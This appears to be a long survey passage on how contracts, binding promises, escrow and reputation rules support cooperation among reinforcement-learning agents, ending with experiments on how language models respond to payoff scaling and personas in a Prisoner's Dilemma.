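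A narrower set of contracts can protect the other player too. If the rules exclude signing payments and require a contract to treat both players alike, the proposer in the running example can do no better than a fine above 1, and both players end up with 2. The players still cooperate here because the game is simple. In general, the theorem relies on a rich set of permitted contracts, so it may not apply when that set is restricted.

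### What the theorem requires

Contracts are rich enough if they can set a separate payment for every joint action in every state, and if those payments can be large enough. Eight agents with nine actions each have about 43 million joint actions in each state. The payments must be able to reach R_max/(1 − γ), where R_max is the largest reward an agent can earn in one step and γ is the discount factor. This is the discounted value of earning R_max at every step forever, which is 100 times R_max when γ is 0.99. Smaller payments may be enough, but they may also achieve nothing. If the largest permitted fine in the running example were 0.5, a player facing a cooperator would still earn 2.5 by defecting and only 2 by cooperating.

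The journal version, *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues, 2024), adds the result that richer sets of contracts lead to higher welfare even when agents see only part of the state. That is a reason to permit more contracts, but it doesn't guarantee that agents reach the optimum.

The payments also depend on knowing who did what. If actions are hidden, the theorem still holds when the next state is enough to tell whether an agent deviated and which one. This requires that, from any given state, no next state can follow both from full compliance and from a deviation, or from deviations by two different agents. A contract can then base its payments on the state before and the state after, which takes at most |S|² entries.

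This condition is hard to meet. Suppose two agents in Cleanup agree to clean, and the contract can depend only on how much waste is left. If one of them leaves to collect apples, the waste level may be the same whichever agent left, so the contract can't fine the right one. It also can't fine both unless a third agent receives the money, because the payments must add up to zero.

Enforcement has to be certain as well. If a fine of 1.5 applied to only half of all defections, its expected size would be 0.75, and defecting would be dominant again.

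The proposer has to know what each player would earn without the contract, which it can work out if it has complete information about the game. Otherwise, it could easily ask for too much. In the running example, if it demanded a signing payment of 1.2, the other player would be left with 0.8 and would refuse, and both would defect and earn 1.

Finally, the theorem assumes that only one player can propose a contract. Suppose instead that both players propose at once and a contract takes effect only if their proposals match. Each proposes the contract that would give it 3 and the other player 1. If either switched to the other's proposal, it would earn 1, the same as when they fail to agree. Neither gains by switching, so there is an equilibrium in which they sign no contract and both defect.

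### Why promises are weaker than contracts

A simpler arrangement would let each player make binding promises of payment without anyone's consent. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) starts from the running example, with 2 subtracted from every payoff. Each player promises to pay the other 1 for cooperating. This exactly offsets the gain from defecting, so mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium. If each promises slightly more than 1, cooperation becomes the dominant strategy.

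But players may be able to make better promises. Jackson and Wilkie (2000), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, studied games in which all players simultaneously announce binding promises, which can depend on everyone's actions, and then play. In one example, two people can each contribute to a public good at a cost of 5. The first contribution is worth 4 to each of them, and the second is worth another 3 to each.

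| | Other contributes | Other doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Contribute** | 2, 2 | −1, 4 |
| **Don't contribute** | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

This is another Prisoner's Dilemma. If each player promises the other 2 for contributing, contributing becomes at least as good as not contributing in every case, and both can end up with 2. However, the row player can do better by changing its promise. It can offer to pay the column player 1.1 for every contribution that either of them makes, including its own. With the column player's promise of 2 still in place, the game becomes:

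| | Column player contributes | Column player doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Row player contributes** | 1.8, 2.2 | −0.1, 3.1 |
| **Row player doesn't** | 2.9, 0.1 | 0, 0 |

The row player now does better by not contributing, whatever the column player does, because having to pay when it contributes cancels over half of what the column player promised it. This commits the row player to keeping its money, and the column player can see that. Contributing alone would cost the column player 1, but the promised 1.1 slightly more than covers that. It therefore contributes, and the row player earns 2.9 instead of 2. Since the column player could do the same, the promises that supported cooperation were never an equilibrium.

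Jackson and Wilkie's general test uses each player's solo payoff, the most that player could secure if it alone could make promises. In a two-player game, any equilibrium in which the players don't randomise must give each of them at least its solo payoff. In the public goods example, each solo payoff is 3, so the players would need 6 between them, but they can earn at most 4. They therefore randomise over which promises to make, and every equilibrium is inefficient.

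In the running example, promises do produce cooperation. A player who wants to defect while the other cooperates has to pay the other at least 1, which leaves it with at most 2, the same as it would get from mutual cooperation. The solo payoffs are therefore 2 each, and only mutual cooperation with 2 for each player meets Jackson and Wilkie's conditions, which also removes the proposer's advantage.

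The two games differ in how much a single player's cooperation achieves. In the public goods example, one contribution produces 3 of the 4 that the players could gain together, and keeping all 3 is better than getting half of 4. In the running example, as in any donation game, one player's cooperation produces exactly half of the possible gain, so buying cooperation is no better than exchanging it. Jackson and Wilkie find that promises generally fail in public goods and commons problems, which include many of the dilemmas people would want to solve.

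Promises can even spoil a game that had a good equilibrium to begin with. Geffner and colleagues give a version of Chicken in which two drivers each swerve or go straight:

| | Column player swerves | Column player goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Row player swerves** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| **Row player goes straight** | 2, 0 | −10, −10 |

The best total is 3, when the row player swerves and the column player goes straight, and this is an equilibrium. But the row player can turn a promise into a threat by committing to pay the column player 20 if that happens. Swerving could then lose the row player 20, so the row player is certain to go straight and the column player has to swerve. The row player gets 2 instead of 1 and never has to pay the 20, but the total falls to 2.

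### More players, escrow and exclusive contracts

Promises are more useful with three or more players because they are harder to undo. In a two-player game, if one player promises to pay the other a large sum M should the promiser take some action, the other can cancel the promise by offering M back. In a three-player game, the first player can promise M to each of the others. Either of them would then have to offer 2M to cancel the promise while receiving only M. Jackson and Wilkie prove that players in games with three or more players can support any outcome at least as good for everyone as some equilibrium of the original game.

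Two players can get the same benefit by having a third party hold deposits, which it returns or keeps depending on what they do. Formally, the third party is a player with no choices to make in the game. But with three or more players, every equilibrium of the original game also remains an equilibrium, including the one in which everybody defects. Coalitions are a further problem, because all the players but one could act together to undo the last player's promises.

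Contracts that need everyone's consent can also be manipulated in these ways. After signing, an agent may still gain by making another promise that changes the incentives again. Jackson and Wilkie suggest a clause that rules out any other contract between the same parties. Christoffersen and colleagues' game already prevents side deals, because agents have one chance to sign one contract and no other way to make payments. In an open market, someone would have to prevent them.

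It is less clear whether the order of the promises matters. Jackson and Wilkie argue that taking turns changes little as long as players can respond to each other's offers. *Alternate contracts for side payments* analyses two players who take turns making offers, and finds that this allows more efficiency of a certain kind than simultaneous offers do.

### Mutual consent and small steps

Geffner and colleagues look for a way to prevent these manipulations while keeping promises voluntary. Their simplest remedy is a vote in which each player, after seeing all the promises, can accept them or cancel them all. If one player tries to exploit the others, they can cancel the promises. They show that with this option, the players can reach any division of the highest possible total payoff that makes everyone better off than in some equilibrium of the original game. But they consider the option unrealistic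 in general because it lets any player annul supposedly binding commitments.

Their alternative has players make promises in small steps. In each round, every player may add promises up to a fixed cap for each outcome. The new promises become public and binding. The players then vote on whether to continue, and if anyone votes to stop, they play the game with the promises made so far. Players may also promise to destroy some of their own payoff instead of paying it to someone else.

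In one of Geffner and colleagues' examples, two players choose between A and B. If both choose A, each gets 0. If both choose B, the first gets 10 and the second loses 3. If they choose differently, each loses 2. Both choosing A is the only equilibrium, but both choosing B gives a higher total of 7. With a single round of unlimited promises, the first player has no reason to share this total fairly. It only has to pay 1, which raises the second player's payoff from −3 to −2. B is then no worse than A for the second player if it expects the first to choose B. The first player ends up with 9 and the second with −2, when the second would have got 0 without any promises.

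Now suppose the cap is 1 per round. The first player promises 1 for both choosing B, then another 1 in the next round, and so on for six rounds:

| Promised so far | First player's payoff if both choose B | Second player's payoff if both choose B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | −3 |
| 1 | 9 | −2 |
| 2 | 8 | −1 |
| 3 | 7 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 |
| 6 | 4 | 3 |

If either player departs from the plan, the other votes to stop and chooses A. Both choosing A is still an equilibrium, because the promises from a single round are too small to overturn it. The player who departed gets 0 instead of 4 or 3. So the first player can't stop after one round and insist on its 9, because the second player would respond by choosing A.

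The general theorem applies when the original game has an equilibrium that small changes in the payoffs can't destroy. If a division of the maximum total gives every player strictly more than that equilibrium does, then with a small enough cap, the players can reach that division in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Mutual defection in the running example is such an equilibrium, because a player who switches to cooperation loses 1. The players could therefore end up with 2 each, 2.9 and 1.1, or any other division of 4 that gives both more than 1.

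Cooperation can fail without this condition. In another of Geffner and colleagues' games, both players get 5 in equilibrium and could get 6 each by cooperating. But the second player is indifferent about leaving that equilibrium, so the first can break it by promising an arbitrarily small payment and force an outcome that gives the first player at least 9 and the second about 2. The first player would therefore never agree to cooperate for 6.

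The small-steps theorem also guarantees less than Christoffersen and colleagues' theorem. It shows that good equilibria exist, but there may be many, so the players still have to agree on which division to aim for. Geffner and colleagues suggest agreeing on a default, such as an equal split of the gains. They also argue that bad equilibria can't be much worse than the original ones, because any player can end the process after the first small promises. The process takes more rounds when the cap is smaller, the payoffs are larger, or there are more players or actions.

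### Teaching agents to sign

A proof about equilibria doesn't show that learning agents will find them. With contracts, agents have to learn what to propose, what to accept and how to act under each contract, and each of these depends on the others. An agent that has never played under a contract can't tell whether the contract is worth signing, and if it starts by refusing every contract, it never gets the experience it needs to learn this.

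Christoffersen and colleagues' training method, Multi-Objective Contract Augmentation Learning (MOCA), separates these tasks into two phases. In the first, the agents play under contracts drawn at random from the permitted set, whether or not they would have signed them, and learn how best to act under each one. In the second, they learn which contracts to propose and accept, given how they now play. The name comes from multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to pursue many reward functions instead of one. In MOCA, each contract produces a different reward function. The order of the phases resembles the reasoning behind subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which one works out what players would do under every contract and then which contract they would choose.

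Christoffersen and colleagues tested contracts in five games, with groups of two, four and eight agents and five training runs each. The games were the Prisoner's Dilemma, which with two agents is identical to the running example, Public Goods, Harvest, Cleanup and a traffic game called Emergency Merge. In Public Goods, each agent invests between 0 and 1, and the group shares 1.2 times the total equally. An agent who invests 1 gets back only 0.6 of it in a group of two, and only 0.15 in a group of eight. But if everyone invests 1, each agent gains 0.2.

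They compared MOCA with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same games with contracts, selfish agents without contracts, and agents that could give gifts at every step. They also trained a joint controller, a single learner that chooses every agent's action to maximise total reward. For a fair comparison, they generally allowed gifts as large as the contract payments, but in Emergency Merge they reduced the maximum gift to 10 per step because gifting worked better that way.

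In complex games such as Cleanup and Harvest, agents trained with MOCA did about as well as the joint controller or better. Ordinary reinforcement learning with contracts also came close to the optimum in several games, so the two-phase training isn't always necessary. Results were weaker in Public Goods and two-agent Harvest. The stakes in Public Goods are low, at 0.2 per agent, and two agents may not deplete the apples in Harvest enough to create much of a dilemma.

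Selfish agents can beat a controller that is trying to maximise the total reward only because the controller hasn't finished learning. It has to search through combinations of everyone's actions, and after the same number of training steps it may still be far from the best policy. Matching the controller therefore doesn't prove that the agents reached the optimum.

The games were also easier to learn than the versions that other researchers used. Agents received a short list of useful facts, such as the positions of the nearest apple, piece of waste and other agent, instead of a view of part of the grid. Lupu and Precup's agents had protected the apples by fighting, but agents in this version of Harvest couldn't, because it had no beam for removing opponents.

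The researchers also designed the permitted contracts by hand for each game. In Cleanup, agents could negotiate over a payment for removing waste. They had to learn how much cleaning was worth to them, but they didn't have to discover that they should pay for cleaning. The theorem's own set of contracts, with a separate payment for every state and joint action, would be far too large for agents to explore. Haupt and colleagues describe the choice of contracts as a trade-off between exploration and exploitation, because a larger set contains better contracts but makes them harder for agents to find. A small set works well if its designer already understands the dilemma, as the researchers did in these experiments.

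## How does reputation support cooperation between strangers, and can learning agents discover it?

Reputation requires a record of what each player did, and later partners who act on it. Unlike transfers and contracts, it doesn't require anyone to pay or sign anything.

When the same two players keep meeting, each can treat the other as it was treated, which biologists call direct reciprocity. Indirect reciprocity can work even if no pair ever meets twice, because players treat a stranger according to how that stranger treated others. In 1998, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund modelled this with a rule called image scoring. In its simplest form, a player has a good record if it cooperated in its latest action and a bad one if it defected. Other players cooperate with partners who have a good record and defect against the rest.

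### When is a good record worth having?

In the running example, a player in good standing among discriminators earns 2 every round. Suppose a player defects every time instead. It meets a new partner each round, and each partner knows its record with probability q. A partner who knows the record defects, so the player earns 1. A partner who doesn't know it gives the player the benefit of the doubt and cooperates, so the player earns 3. The defector's average is

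q × 1 + (1 − q) × 3 = 3 − 2q,

which is less than 2 only when q is above 1/2. In any donation game with cost c and benefit b, a constant defector gets (1 − q)b per round and a cooperator gets b − c, so cooperating pays when

q > c/b.

If partners know the record less often than this, or if a defector can simply come back under a new name, defecting pays.

When every record is public, q is 1, and whether cooperating is better depends on how long the interaction is likely to last. Suppose players never cooperate with anyone who has defected, and after each round another follows with continuation probability δ. A player who always cooperates can expect a total of 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ). A player who defects gets 3 once and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both totals by 1 − δ shows that cooperating is better when 2 > 3 − 2δ, which means δ > 1/2.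 The general condition is δ > c/b.

*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives the same threshold for two players who meet repeatedly and never forgive a defection. Public records therefore let strangers deter a defector as well as one permanent partner could.

The exclusion doesn't have to be permanent. Suppose a player can restore its record by cooperating once. Defecting now saves it 1, but in the next round it cooperates as usual while its partner withholds the usual 2, a discounted loss of 2δ. The threshold is therefore still 1/2. Forgiveness is also safer among learning agents, which sometimes act at random to explore. If exclusion were permanent, an agent that defected by accident in one round out of twenty would last only 20 rounds on average.

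Geng and colleagues combine the two conditions for agents that learn under image scoring. Discriminating is stable if γq > c/b, where the discount factor γ replaces the continuation probability and q is the probability that a partner knows a player's record. In the running example with γ = 0.9, q would have to exceed 56%.

### Why the rule must consider whom a player refused

In Geng and colleagues' simulations of image scoring, agents that began by always defecting learned to cooperate only with partners who had good records. But the simulations had agents always defect against partners with bad records, so the agents only had to learn whether to cooperate with good ones. A selfish agent with a free choice would not keep refusing bad partners, because under image scoring, refusing a bad partner damages its own record as much as refusing a good one. Cooperating lowers its payoff by 1 in either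 case, and the resulting good record is worth the same in the next round. So whenever an agent benefits from cooperating with a good partner, it also benefits from cooperating with a bad one. If everyone cooperates with bad partners, nobody punishes defectors, and a bad record is no longer a disadvantage.

The remedy is an assessment rule that also takes the partner's record into account. Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa studied such rules systematically in 2004. A rule based on the action and the partner's record has to cover four cases, and it can call each one good or bad, so there are 16 possible rules. One of the most successful is stern judging:

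| What the player did | Partner's record | New record under image scoring | New record under stern judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | Good | Good | Good |
| Defected | Good | Bad | Bad |
| Cooperated | Bad | Good | Bad |
| Defected | Bad | Bad | Good |

The rules differ only when the partner has a bad record. Under stern judging, a player who helps such a partner loses 1 unit of payoff and its good record, and refusing avoids both losses. Discriminating is now the best choice with both kinds of partner. Simple standing, a milder rule, differs from stern judging only in letting a player who helps a bad partner keep its good record.

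Both belong to the "leading eight", a set of assessment rules with matching strategies that can sustain cooperation. Some of these rules also depend on the player's own earlier record. Geng and colleagues find that with public records, all eight are stable for learning agents when γ > c/b.

These rules need more information than image scoring does. Anyone judging a refusal has to know the partner's record at the time, and different observers have to agree about it. Suppose player A refuses player B after seeing B defect. An observer who missed that defection believes B is good and gives A a bad record. Others may then refuse A, and their records get worse too if someone else still thinks well of A. *Gossip Agents* (Wu, 2026) cites work in evolutionary biology showing that such disagreement can undermine cooperation. If opinions are statistically independent, no cooperative rule is evolutionarily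 stable.

### Do learning agents find these equilibria?

Even under stern judging, everyone defecting all the time is still an equilibrium. If nobody pays attention to records, no player gains by being the first to earn a good one. *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* (Anastassacos, García and colleagues, 2021) therefore compares the situation to Stag Hunt, where learners also have to reach the better of two equilibria.

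Agents also have to agree on what the labels mean. "Good" and "bad" are just 1 and 0 to a learning agent. Suppose everyone cooperates with partners labelled 0 and defects against those labelled 1. Under stern judging, both actions earn a 0, so everyone ends up labelled 0 and everyone cooperates. This convention works as well as the usual one, but a population split between the two doesn't cooperate reliably.

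Anastassacos and colleagues tested whether agents could solve these problems by trial and error. The agents used Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a table of the reward it expects from each action in each situation and usually takes the action with the higher value. Agents in groups of ten met in random pairs, 200 times per episode for 10,000 episodes. Cooperating reduced an agent's reward by 1, and the researchers varied the benefit. They imposed stern judging, so the agents only had to learn how to respond to the records.

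They mostly failed. With a benefit of 5, they cooperated about as little as under a rule that gives everyone a bad record whatever they do. Evolutionary models, in which agents copy others who do well, predict 70 to 75% cooperation at that benefit. With a benefit of 10, cooperation reached about 40%. The running example has a benefit of only 2, which makes cooperation even harder.

Anastassacos and colleagues give two reasons. A Q-learner treats the others' current behaviour as fixed, so it doesn't account for the possibility that they might come to reward a good record. Behaviour is also erratic at the start of training, so an agent's early observations are a poor guide to the others' later strategies.

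They tried two interventions. One was to include some agents with fixed behaviour, which always discriminated. The other, which they call introspection, was to mix into each agent's reward the payoff it would have got from playing a copy of itself. An agent that defects against its own copy does badly, so this makes defection less attractive. They also ran a harder version without an imposed rule, in which a randomly chosen agent judged each encounter and agents had to learn how to judge. The results with a benefit of 5 were:

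| Intervention | Stern judging imposed | Agents learn to judge as well |
|---|---|---|
| None | Mostly defection | Defection |
| Fixed discriminators | Reliable cooperation once they make up 20% of the group | 30% cooperation among learners, even when half the group is fixed |
| Introspection | Up to 75% cooperation | Better than fixed discriminators alone, but inconsistent |
| Both | At least 90% cooperation with 5% fixed | 80% cooperation with half the group fixed |

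Fixed discriminators show the learners what the labels mean, and with enough of them, the learners adopted the same strategy. Introspection encourages cooperation but doesn't favour cooperating with "good" partners over cooperating with "bad" ones. Agents with introspection alone used conditional strategies almost 90% of the time, but were sometimes split between these two conventions.

When agents learned to judge with both interventions in place, they settled on image scoring 75% of the time. Anastassacos and colleagues describe this outcome as stable, although selfish players should gain by also helping bad partners. The result is consistent with that argument because half the agents couldn't change their behaviour and the others weren't purely selfish. Agents also got no reward for judging well, so they had little reason to learn a subtler rule.

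Geng and colleagues report better results with their own Q-learners. When they supplied the assessment rules, agents that began by always defecting could reach each of the leading eight strategies. They argue that random variation in experience can push agents out of a bad equilibrium, and does so faster when agents update after fewer interactions. They demonstrated this in a one-off Stag Hunt, where agents that updated after fewer interactions moved from defection to cooperation sooner. Whether learners find a cooperative equilibrium may therefore depend on settings unrelated to the payoffs or the reputation rule, such as the number of interactions between updates.

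### Giving agents a reason to care

A designer can also make agents value reputation directly. McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, did this in Cleanup, where somebody has to leave the apples and clean the river. They added a term to each agent's reward:

−α · max(c̄ − c, 0) − β · max(c − c̄, 0),

where c is how much the agent has cleaned and c̄ is the group's average. They drew α from between 2.4 and 3.0 and β from between 0.16 and 0.20. An agent therefore loses about 15 times as much for falling below the average as for exceeding it by the same amount.

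They trained 120 agents under a condition where everyone could tell who had cleaned, and 120 under a condition where the agents were largely indistinguishable. They also had 120 people play in groups of five, for seven episodes under each condition, and paid them according to their scores. Both the agents and the people cleaned more and earned more when they could identify one another. Both also took turns cleaning rather than each looking after a stretch of river, and groups that took turns more earned more.

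The agreement with human behaviour suggests that concern for reputation can explain how people share such work. It doesn't show that selfish agents discover the value of reputation, because McKee and colleagues built this concern into the reward. The participants weren't really strangers either. Each group stayed together for several episodes and its members could fine one another, so people could also respond to how others had treated them personally.

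In *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, Baker (2020) changed the agents' experience in training rather than building reputation into them. In every episode, agents shared reward in random proportions with the other members of a randomly formed group. Each agent saw only a noisy version of these proportions, and some saw more noise than others, so an agent often had to judge from another's behaviour whether that agent was a friend or a rival. Baker then tested the agents in the ordinary game, where each received only its own reward.

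The payoffs were those of the running example, doubled and then reduced by 2, so the threshold for the continuation probability is again 1/2. Baker set this probability to 0.9 for two agents, and three-agent games lasted twice as long on average. Selfish learners could therefore have sustained cooperation, but two of them converged on always defecting. Agents with the randomised training learned to cooperate with each other and to retaliate against defectors.

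To test for indirect reciprocity, Baker had three agents take turns playing in pairs while everyone watched. In one test, an agent sat out until the last round, then faced an opponent it had only observed, which had either always cooperated or always defected. The agent defected much more often against the defector. Selfish agents never learned to do this, and neither did agents that shared rewards in training but knew exactly who shared with whom.

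In a harder test, an agent first played with a cooperative partner, then watched that partner play a constant defector, and finally played both. It should have cooperated with its former partner and defected against the defector. In some training runs, it cooperated up to 60% more with its former partner than with the defector, but it was far from perfect. Its own experience with that partner may also have helped, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of reputation.

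Baker's agents learned to remember others' conduct without being given a rule for scoring it, but the method needs someone to control every agent's reward during training. It also relies on every agent seeing every action. Baker tested indirect reciprocity with only three agents and expected learning to become much harder in larger groups.

### Scaling rewards by reputation

Ren, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, let agents work out their own ratings and use them to change one another's rewards. Their method, LR2, gives each agent one network for choosing actions and another for rating its neighbours. Reputation P is a running average of the ratings an agent receives, from 0 to 1, and the agent trains on

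r = [β + (1 − β)P] × r_game.

If β is 0.5, an agent keeps its whole game reward when its reputation is perfect and half when its reputation is the worst possible. An agent learns to give ratings that lead its neighbours to treat it better and to keep those ratings close to the ones others give.

Ren and colleagues placed 400 agents on a grid, where each played with the same four neighbours throughout. They compared LR2 with agents that saw only their neighbours' past actions, and with agents that saw reputations but whose rewards didn't depend on them. The figures are the share of agents that cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma after training.

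| Method | Benefit 11 times the cost | Benefit 4.3 times the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Past actions only | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Reputation visible | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| LR2 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

Seeing reputations was enough to produce cooperation only when the cost of cooperating was very low, and the harder game needed a change to the rewards. Even that game is much easier than the running example, where the benefit is only twice the cost. In another set of experiments, cooperators eventually died out under LR2 as Ren and colleagues raised the temptation to defect from 1.30 to 1.37, with a loss of 0.33 for cooperating alone. On the same scale, the running example has a temptation of 2 and a loss of 1.

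Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that multiplying the reward also means a better reputation increases the loss from cooperating with a defector, because that reward is negative. If the loss is 0.3 before multiplying and β is 0.5, an agent with the worst reputation loses 0.15 and an agent with the best loses 0.3. This can discourage cooperation early in training, when many partners still defect. Adding a constant that makes every payoff positive would remove this problem without changing the dilemma.

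LR2 needs considerable access to training. Neighbours' ratings have to enter each agent's reward, and an owner who wanted a purely selfish agent could set β to 1 to ignore them. As in LIO, the update to an agent's ratings depends on how its neighbours' policies change in response, so the training program needs those policies. Each agent also keeps the same neighbours throughout the experiment, so the results don't show that LR2 would work between strangers.

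Wu also puts reputation into the reward, but lets partners change and information spread. Each agent judges the others it can see by a fixed rule for good and bad behaviour, then averages its opinions with those of nearby agents. Wu varies the distance over which agents share opinions, so that opinions stay private, spread locally or reach everyone. The agents exchange numbers, whereas language models could gossip in words.

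One of Wu's two games uses the running example's payoffs and regroups the agents at random every round. The other is Harvest, where agents can exhaust the apples. In both games, how far opinions spread affected cooperation. In Harvest, sharing opinions increased the rewards from the game and made the agents more peaceful. The designer still has to decide what counts as good behaviour and make the agents' rewards depend on it.

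### Following an action through the reputation system

In *The Reciprocity Gradient*, Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026) try to make the benefit of a good reputation easier to learn without changing the rewards. When one agent helps another, the recipient rates it, and the helper gets nothing back until later partners see the rating. Those partners' actions affect their own reputations too, so one action can influence an agent's reward along many paths. An ordinary learner sees only the eventual rewards, mixed with the effects of everything else that happened.

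Their method calculates these effects with the chain rule. Let θ be the parameters of agent i's policy, aᵢ how much it gives to a partner, σ the rating it gets for this, sᵢ its resulting reputation, and aⱼ how much a later partner j gives to it. With benefit b, one path contributes

b · (∂aⱼ/∂sᵢ) · (∂sᵢ/∂σ) · (∂σ/∂aᵢ) · (∂aᵢ/∂θ).

From right to left, the terms show how a small change in the policy changes the gift, which changes the rating, which changes the reputation, which changes what the later partner gives. The method adds up the effects along all such paths and subtracts the cost of giving. It trains the agent's own ratings of others in the same way.

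The agent can't see the others' policies, so it uses public observations from earlier encounters to model how each of them acts and rates, then trains against these models. In a test with one partner whose cooperation depended on reputations and another that always defected, the agent earned 99% of the full-cooperation benchmark, as much as it did with direct access to the others' policies. LR2 and an ordinary reinforcement-learning method both learned to give almost nothing, whatever the partner's reputation.

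When no pair could meet twice, the figure fell to 79%. The agent still treated partners according to their reputations, but it rated everyone the same. Some of the original success therefore came from repeated meetings rather than reputation alone.

The method needs enough public records of actions and ratings to model each partner accurately. It also assumes that the other agents already follow a reputation system and don't change while the learner adapts. Lin and colleagues show that a newcomer can learn to fit into such a population, but they don't test whether a group of learners could create a reputation system.

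### Learning to judge from the game's own reward

Song and colleagues try to get a reputation system to emerge among agents called COOPER. These agents have no fixed assessment rule, and their reward doesn't include reputation. Each agent holds an opinion of every other agent, from −1 to 1. Before an encounter, it combines its opinions with those of its neighbours in a social network. It then chooses an action, and afterwards updates its opinion of the partner based on their last two interactions.

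Each agent's choice of action depends on its opinions, so the game's rewards train both how it forms opinions and how it acts on them. During these updates, the agent uses its opinion from after the encounter rather than before, so that it reflects what the partner has just done. A further training term pulls each agent's opinions towards its neighbours' average.

Ten COOPER agents learned to cooperate in a donation game with a cost of 0.3 and a benefit of 0.5, a harder ratio than the running example's. They cooperated most in networks with a few highly connected agents. Cooperation dropped considerably when agents couldn't share opinions. It never emerged without the updates from direct experience, because the opinions agents shared then had no connection to anyone's behaviour. The improvement was modest in a grid game where agents moved around collecting coins.

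A single COOPER agent could also start cooperation in a group that had a reputation rule but kept defecting. Song and colleagues placed one among agents that cooperated only with partners whose reputation was above 0.5. It cooperated until its own reputation passed that level, and the others began to cooperate with it. When it was well connected, its good opinion of the others also spread, and they started cooperating with one another. In a mixed group, it cooperated slightly less with agents that helped everyone regardless of reputation, since it had less to lose by exploiting them.

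The conventions that COOPER agents developed among themselves are not much like the leading eight. In fully connected groups, the agents tended to defect against partners they had cooperated with before and to cooperate with those they had defected against. This seems closer to taking turns than to rewarding good conduct. Pairs could meet again and remember their last two interactions, so some of the cooperation may be direct reciprocity.

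COOPER is easier than LR2 to use with agents from different owners because it doesn't need access to other agents' policies or rewards. But in the experiments where cooperation emerged from scratch, every agent used the same training method, including the term that encourages agreement. The opinions that agents report to each other are also the ones that guide their own choices, so they have no way to lie about one another.

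## Do payments move a language model as reward moves a trained agent?

When one LIO agent paid another to clean the river, training made cleaning more likely whether or not the cleaner had information about where its reward came from. A language model with fixed weights receives a payment only as text, so the payment has the intended effect only if the model correctly accounts for it when choosing an action.

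The contract in the running example makes a defector pay the other player 1.5. For this fine to deter a language model, the model has to read the clause together with the payoffs, because if it overlooks the fine it still compares 3 with 2 and defects. It also has to believe that someone will collect the fine, care about the points it would lose, and work out that 3 minus 1.5 is less than 2. Even a partial failure at one of these steps can lead the model to defect. If it gives a point of fine only half the weight of a point from the game, it treats the fine as 0.75, and defecting still looks better by 0.25.

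Reinforcement learners can also misjudge a payment, but they tend to learn from the losses that follow, whereas a language model with fixed weights can repeat the mistake in every new conversation.

### What would change hands?

In the earlier experiments, agents usually paid out of the same reward they were trained to increase. A language model may pay in a quantity it was not trained to increase, because "utility" can refer to any of four things.

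| What moves | Who bears the loss | Can one agent give it to another? | What would make the agent act on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points named in a prompt | Nobody outside the game | Yes, by changing numbers in the text | An instruction to earn points, or habits from training |
| Reward during fine-tuning | Nobody, unless the trainer deducts it from another agent's reward | Yes, if someone controls the training of both | The training algorithm, whatever the model understands |
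| Outcomes the model appears to prefer | Whoever the outcome would have helped, and perhaps the model | Usually not, for lack of a common unit | A preference that also works as a motive |
| The principal's money or computing budget | The principal, meaning the person or organisation the agent acts for | Yes | Instructions or training to look after the principal's interests |

Preferred outcomes are the hardest to transfer. If one model ranks saving giant pandas highly and another ranks a tax reform highly, withholding the first model's preferred outcome does nothing for the second. Researchers can fit a utility scale to each model's choices, but the scales have no common unit, so it isn't clear what it would mean for payments between the two models to add up to zero.

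Money avoids this problem, since one principal receives each dollar that another pays. But the agent decides whether to pay, while its principal loses the dollar. A computing budget is a partial exception, because an agent with a smaller budget can do less, whether or not it cares about the budget.

### The same game in different units

If a model responded to points as game theory assumes, multiplying every payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma by ten wouldn't change its choice. Against a cooperator, defecting would earn 30 points and cooperating 20, which is the same decision as 3 or 2. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five commercial models.

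Each model played ten-round games against itself and knew the number of rounds. The prompt described a criminal interrogation and asked each player to keep its total penalty low. If both players cooperated, each received a penalty of 2. If both defected, each received 6. If only one defected, it received 0 and the other received 10. Han and colleagues multiplied these penalties by ten factors, from 0.01 to 1,000, and ran the games in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic. They also told each player either that it was cooperative or that it was selfish. The experiment produced 200,000 decisions.

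The last two columns below give the cooperation rate under the cooperative persona minus the rate under the selfish one, in percentage points.

| Model | Lowest and highest cooperation across the ten scales | Persona effect, no penalty above 1 | Persona effect, larger penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% to 45% | −22 | +21 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% to 68% | −14 | +2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% to 87% | −46 | +22 |
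| Qwen3 235B | 40% to 49% | −91 | −68 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% to 91% | −44 | −30 |

When Han and colleagues shuffled the scale labels at random, they almost never got spreads this wide between the lowest and highest rates, so chance is unlikely to explain them. Grok mostly defected at the smallest stakes and mostly cooperated at ordinary ones, but Qwen became slightly less cooperative as the stakes rose. Four of the five models were most sensitive to scale in English.

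Even more strangely, with the smallest penalties, every model cooperated more when the prompt called it selfish, and Qwen and Grok did so at every penalty size. Perhaps a suspect described as "cooperative" tends to cooperate with the interrogators, but the experiment doesn't establish the cause. That alone wouldn't explain why Claude and Gemini showed the opposite pattern when the penalties were larger.

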